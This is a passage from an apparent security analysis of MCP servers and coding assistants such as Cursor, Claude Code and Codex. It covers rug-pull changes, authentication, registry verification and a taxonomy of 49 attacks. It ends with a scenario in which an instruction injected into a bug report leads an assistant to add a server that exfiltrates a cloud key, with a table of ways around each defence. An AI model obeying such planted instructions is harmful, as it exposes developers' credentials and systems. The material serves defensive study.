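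Protecting a settings file from changes by the model also does not help if a stranger wrote the file. In Cursor, a project's sandbox settings override the developer's own, but not company policy or Cursor's fixed rules. A project can also supply plain-English guidance on what Cursor's reviewing model should allow. Claude Code accepts project settings that exempt commands from its sandbox, unless the developer or an administrator has blocked such exemptions. Opening a stranger's project can therefore weaken the developer's sandbox.

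### Asking again when something changes

Requiring developers to approve an entry again when it changes protects them if a harmless entry later becomes malicious. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* uses the term "rug pull" for this kind of attack when a remote server changes its tools or their descriptions. MCPoison showed that a local entry can also become malicious after approval.

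Visual Studio Code can ask the developer to approve an MCP server again when its configuration changes. However, servers defined in the project folder, which are the ones a stranger's branch can alter, inherit Workspace Trust instead. A second prompt would also not protect a developer who approves the new configuration without reading it.

It is hard to decide which changes should trigger a prompt. Listings change so often in Kraishan's registry data that prompting for every change would frequently interrupt users over minor edits. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that people who see too many prompts approve them by reflex. Prompting only for a new host would interrupt users rarely but would miss a malicious package update.

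A reasonable compromise is to ask the developer to approve a new command, package version or host, and to show the old and new values together. Cursor's fix for MCPoison shows that vendors can add such a check fairly easily. Nobody seems to have measured how often developers recognize a malicious change when shown one.

### Authentication by default

A login requirement stops strangers from calling a server directly. It would have blocked the same-network attack on mcp-atlassian, and requiring a token was the main part of the fix for MCP Inspector. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that a local HTTP server require a token or use a channel that only selected programs on the machine can open. It also forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for another service or treating a session ID as proof of identity.

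Developers copy defaults, and Kraishan blamed templates and frameworks for the registry servers that lack authentication. Requiring a token in those templates would protect new servers whose developers never thought about authentication. It would also make small local tools slower to set up, and operators would have to issue and replace the tokens. A predictable token, like many that Padilla found, adds little protection.

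Authentication does not stop prompt injection, because the assistant that follows the attacker's instructions already has a valid token. It also did not protect LiteLLM or Flowise from their own users, so those products needed limits on what each logged-in user could do.

### Checking what a registry delivers

Verification checks whether the installed code is the code that somebody reviewed. The fix for Plugin4Shell does this exactly and takes only one line, and it worked in Codex.

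A remote server is harder to verify because the developer never downloads its code. The Coalition for Secure AI's list of controls includes remote attestation, in which a machine proves which software it is running. Attestation requires far more from a server's operator than publishing a hash does.

Neither method shows that the reviewed code is safe. A malicious author can submit harmful code from the start, and OX Security's test suggests that many registries would list it. Pinning also delays security fixes, since users stay on the old version until someone reviews the new one.

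### Which component should enforce each defence?

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the component that should stop them. It assigns each attack a primary defence, at the earliest point where a component can both detect and prevent it, and a secondary defence to limit the damage if the first fails. For a server that turns malicious after approval, the registry is the primary defence and the host is the secondary one. The registry can examine only what the server's author submits, but the host can observe what the server does later.

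They then judged which of these attacks each of 13 security tools could address. Six of the attacks show how uneven the coverage is.

| Component with primary responsibility | Attack | Tools that cover it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Hidden instructions in a tool's description | 11 |
| Model provider | Prompt injection | 8 |
| MCP server | Weak server authentication | 2 |
| Host | Remote code execution | 1 |
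| MCP client or SDK | Command execution | 1 |
| Network transport | DNS rebinding | 1 |

Coverage is good for attacks that a tool can detect by inspecting text, but poor for attacks that start a process or open a connection. Most measures against remote code execution and server-side request forgery therefore have to come from the makers of hosts, servers and SDKs. The taxonomy does not settle the dispute between OX Security and Anthropic, because it assigns remote code execution to the host but command execution to the client or SDK.

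The counts show what each tool is designed to do, not how many attacks it stopped. They also understate how well hosts are protected, because the 13 tools are mostly separate scanners and gateways and do not include the sandboxes built into Codex or Cursor. The DNS rebinding count is doubtful because Rostamzadeh and colleagues define that attack as reassigning a server's name to another endpoint, which is broader than the browser attack on local servers.

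Their percentages for whole components are even less reliable. According to the text, only one tool has any transport coverage, but the table beside it lists two others at 25%. The paper also describes the registry as both one of the best protected components and one of the worst.

### Five places to stop one attack

Suppose a developer keeps a cloud access key in a file in their home folder and asks an assistant to fix a reported bug. The bug report contains an injected instruction to add an MCP server to the project's configuration. The model edits the configuration, and the host starts the new server. The server reads the key and sends it to the attacker, who uses it from another computer.

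| Step | What would stop it | How the attack could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model edits the configuration | A protected configuration file | The model changes a build script instead |
| The host starts the server | Approval of each new or changed command | The developer approves without reading |
| The program reads the key | Isolation that covers MCP servers and blocks the key | The program runs outside the sandbox |
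| The program sends the key | A short list of permitted sites | The attacker has an account on a permitted site |
| The attacker uses the key | A key with few permissions that expires soon | The attacker acts quickly, within those permissions |

Authentication does not stop this attack, because the attacker never connects to a server. Registry verification helps only if the host refuses servers not in a reviewed catalogue.

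Claude Code's command sandbox would give only partial protection here. It would stop a shell command from changing the configuration file, but the model could propose the same change through the file-editing tool, which follows separate permission rules. If the developer approved both the edit and the new server, the server would start outside the sandbox with access to the key and the internet. In a container without the key, the same two mistaken approvals would still let the attacker run code, but there would be no key to steal.
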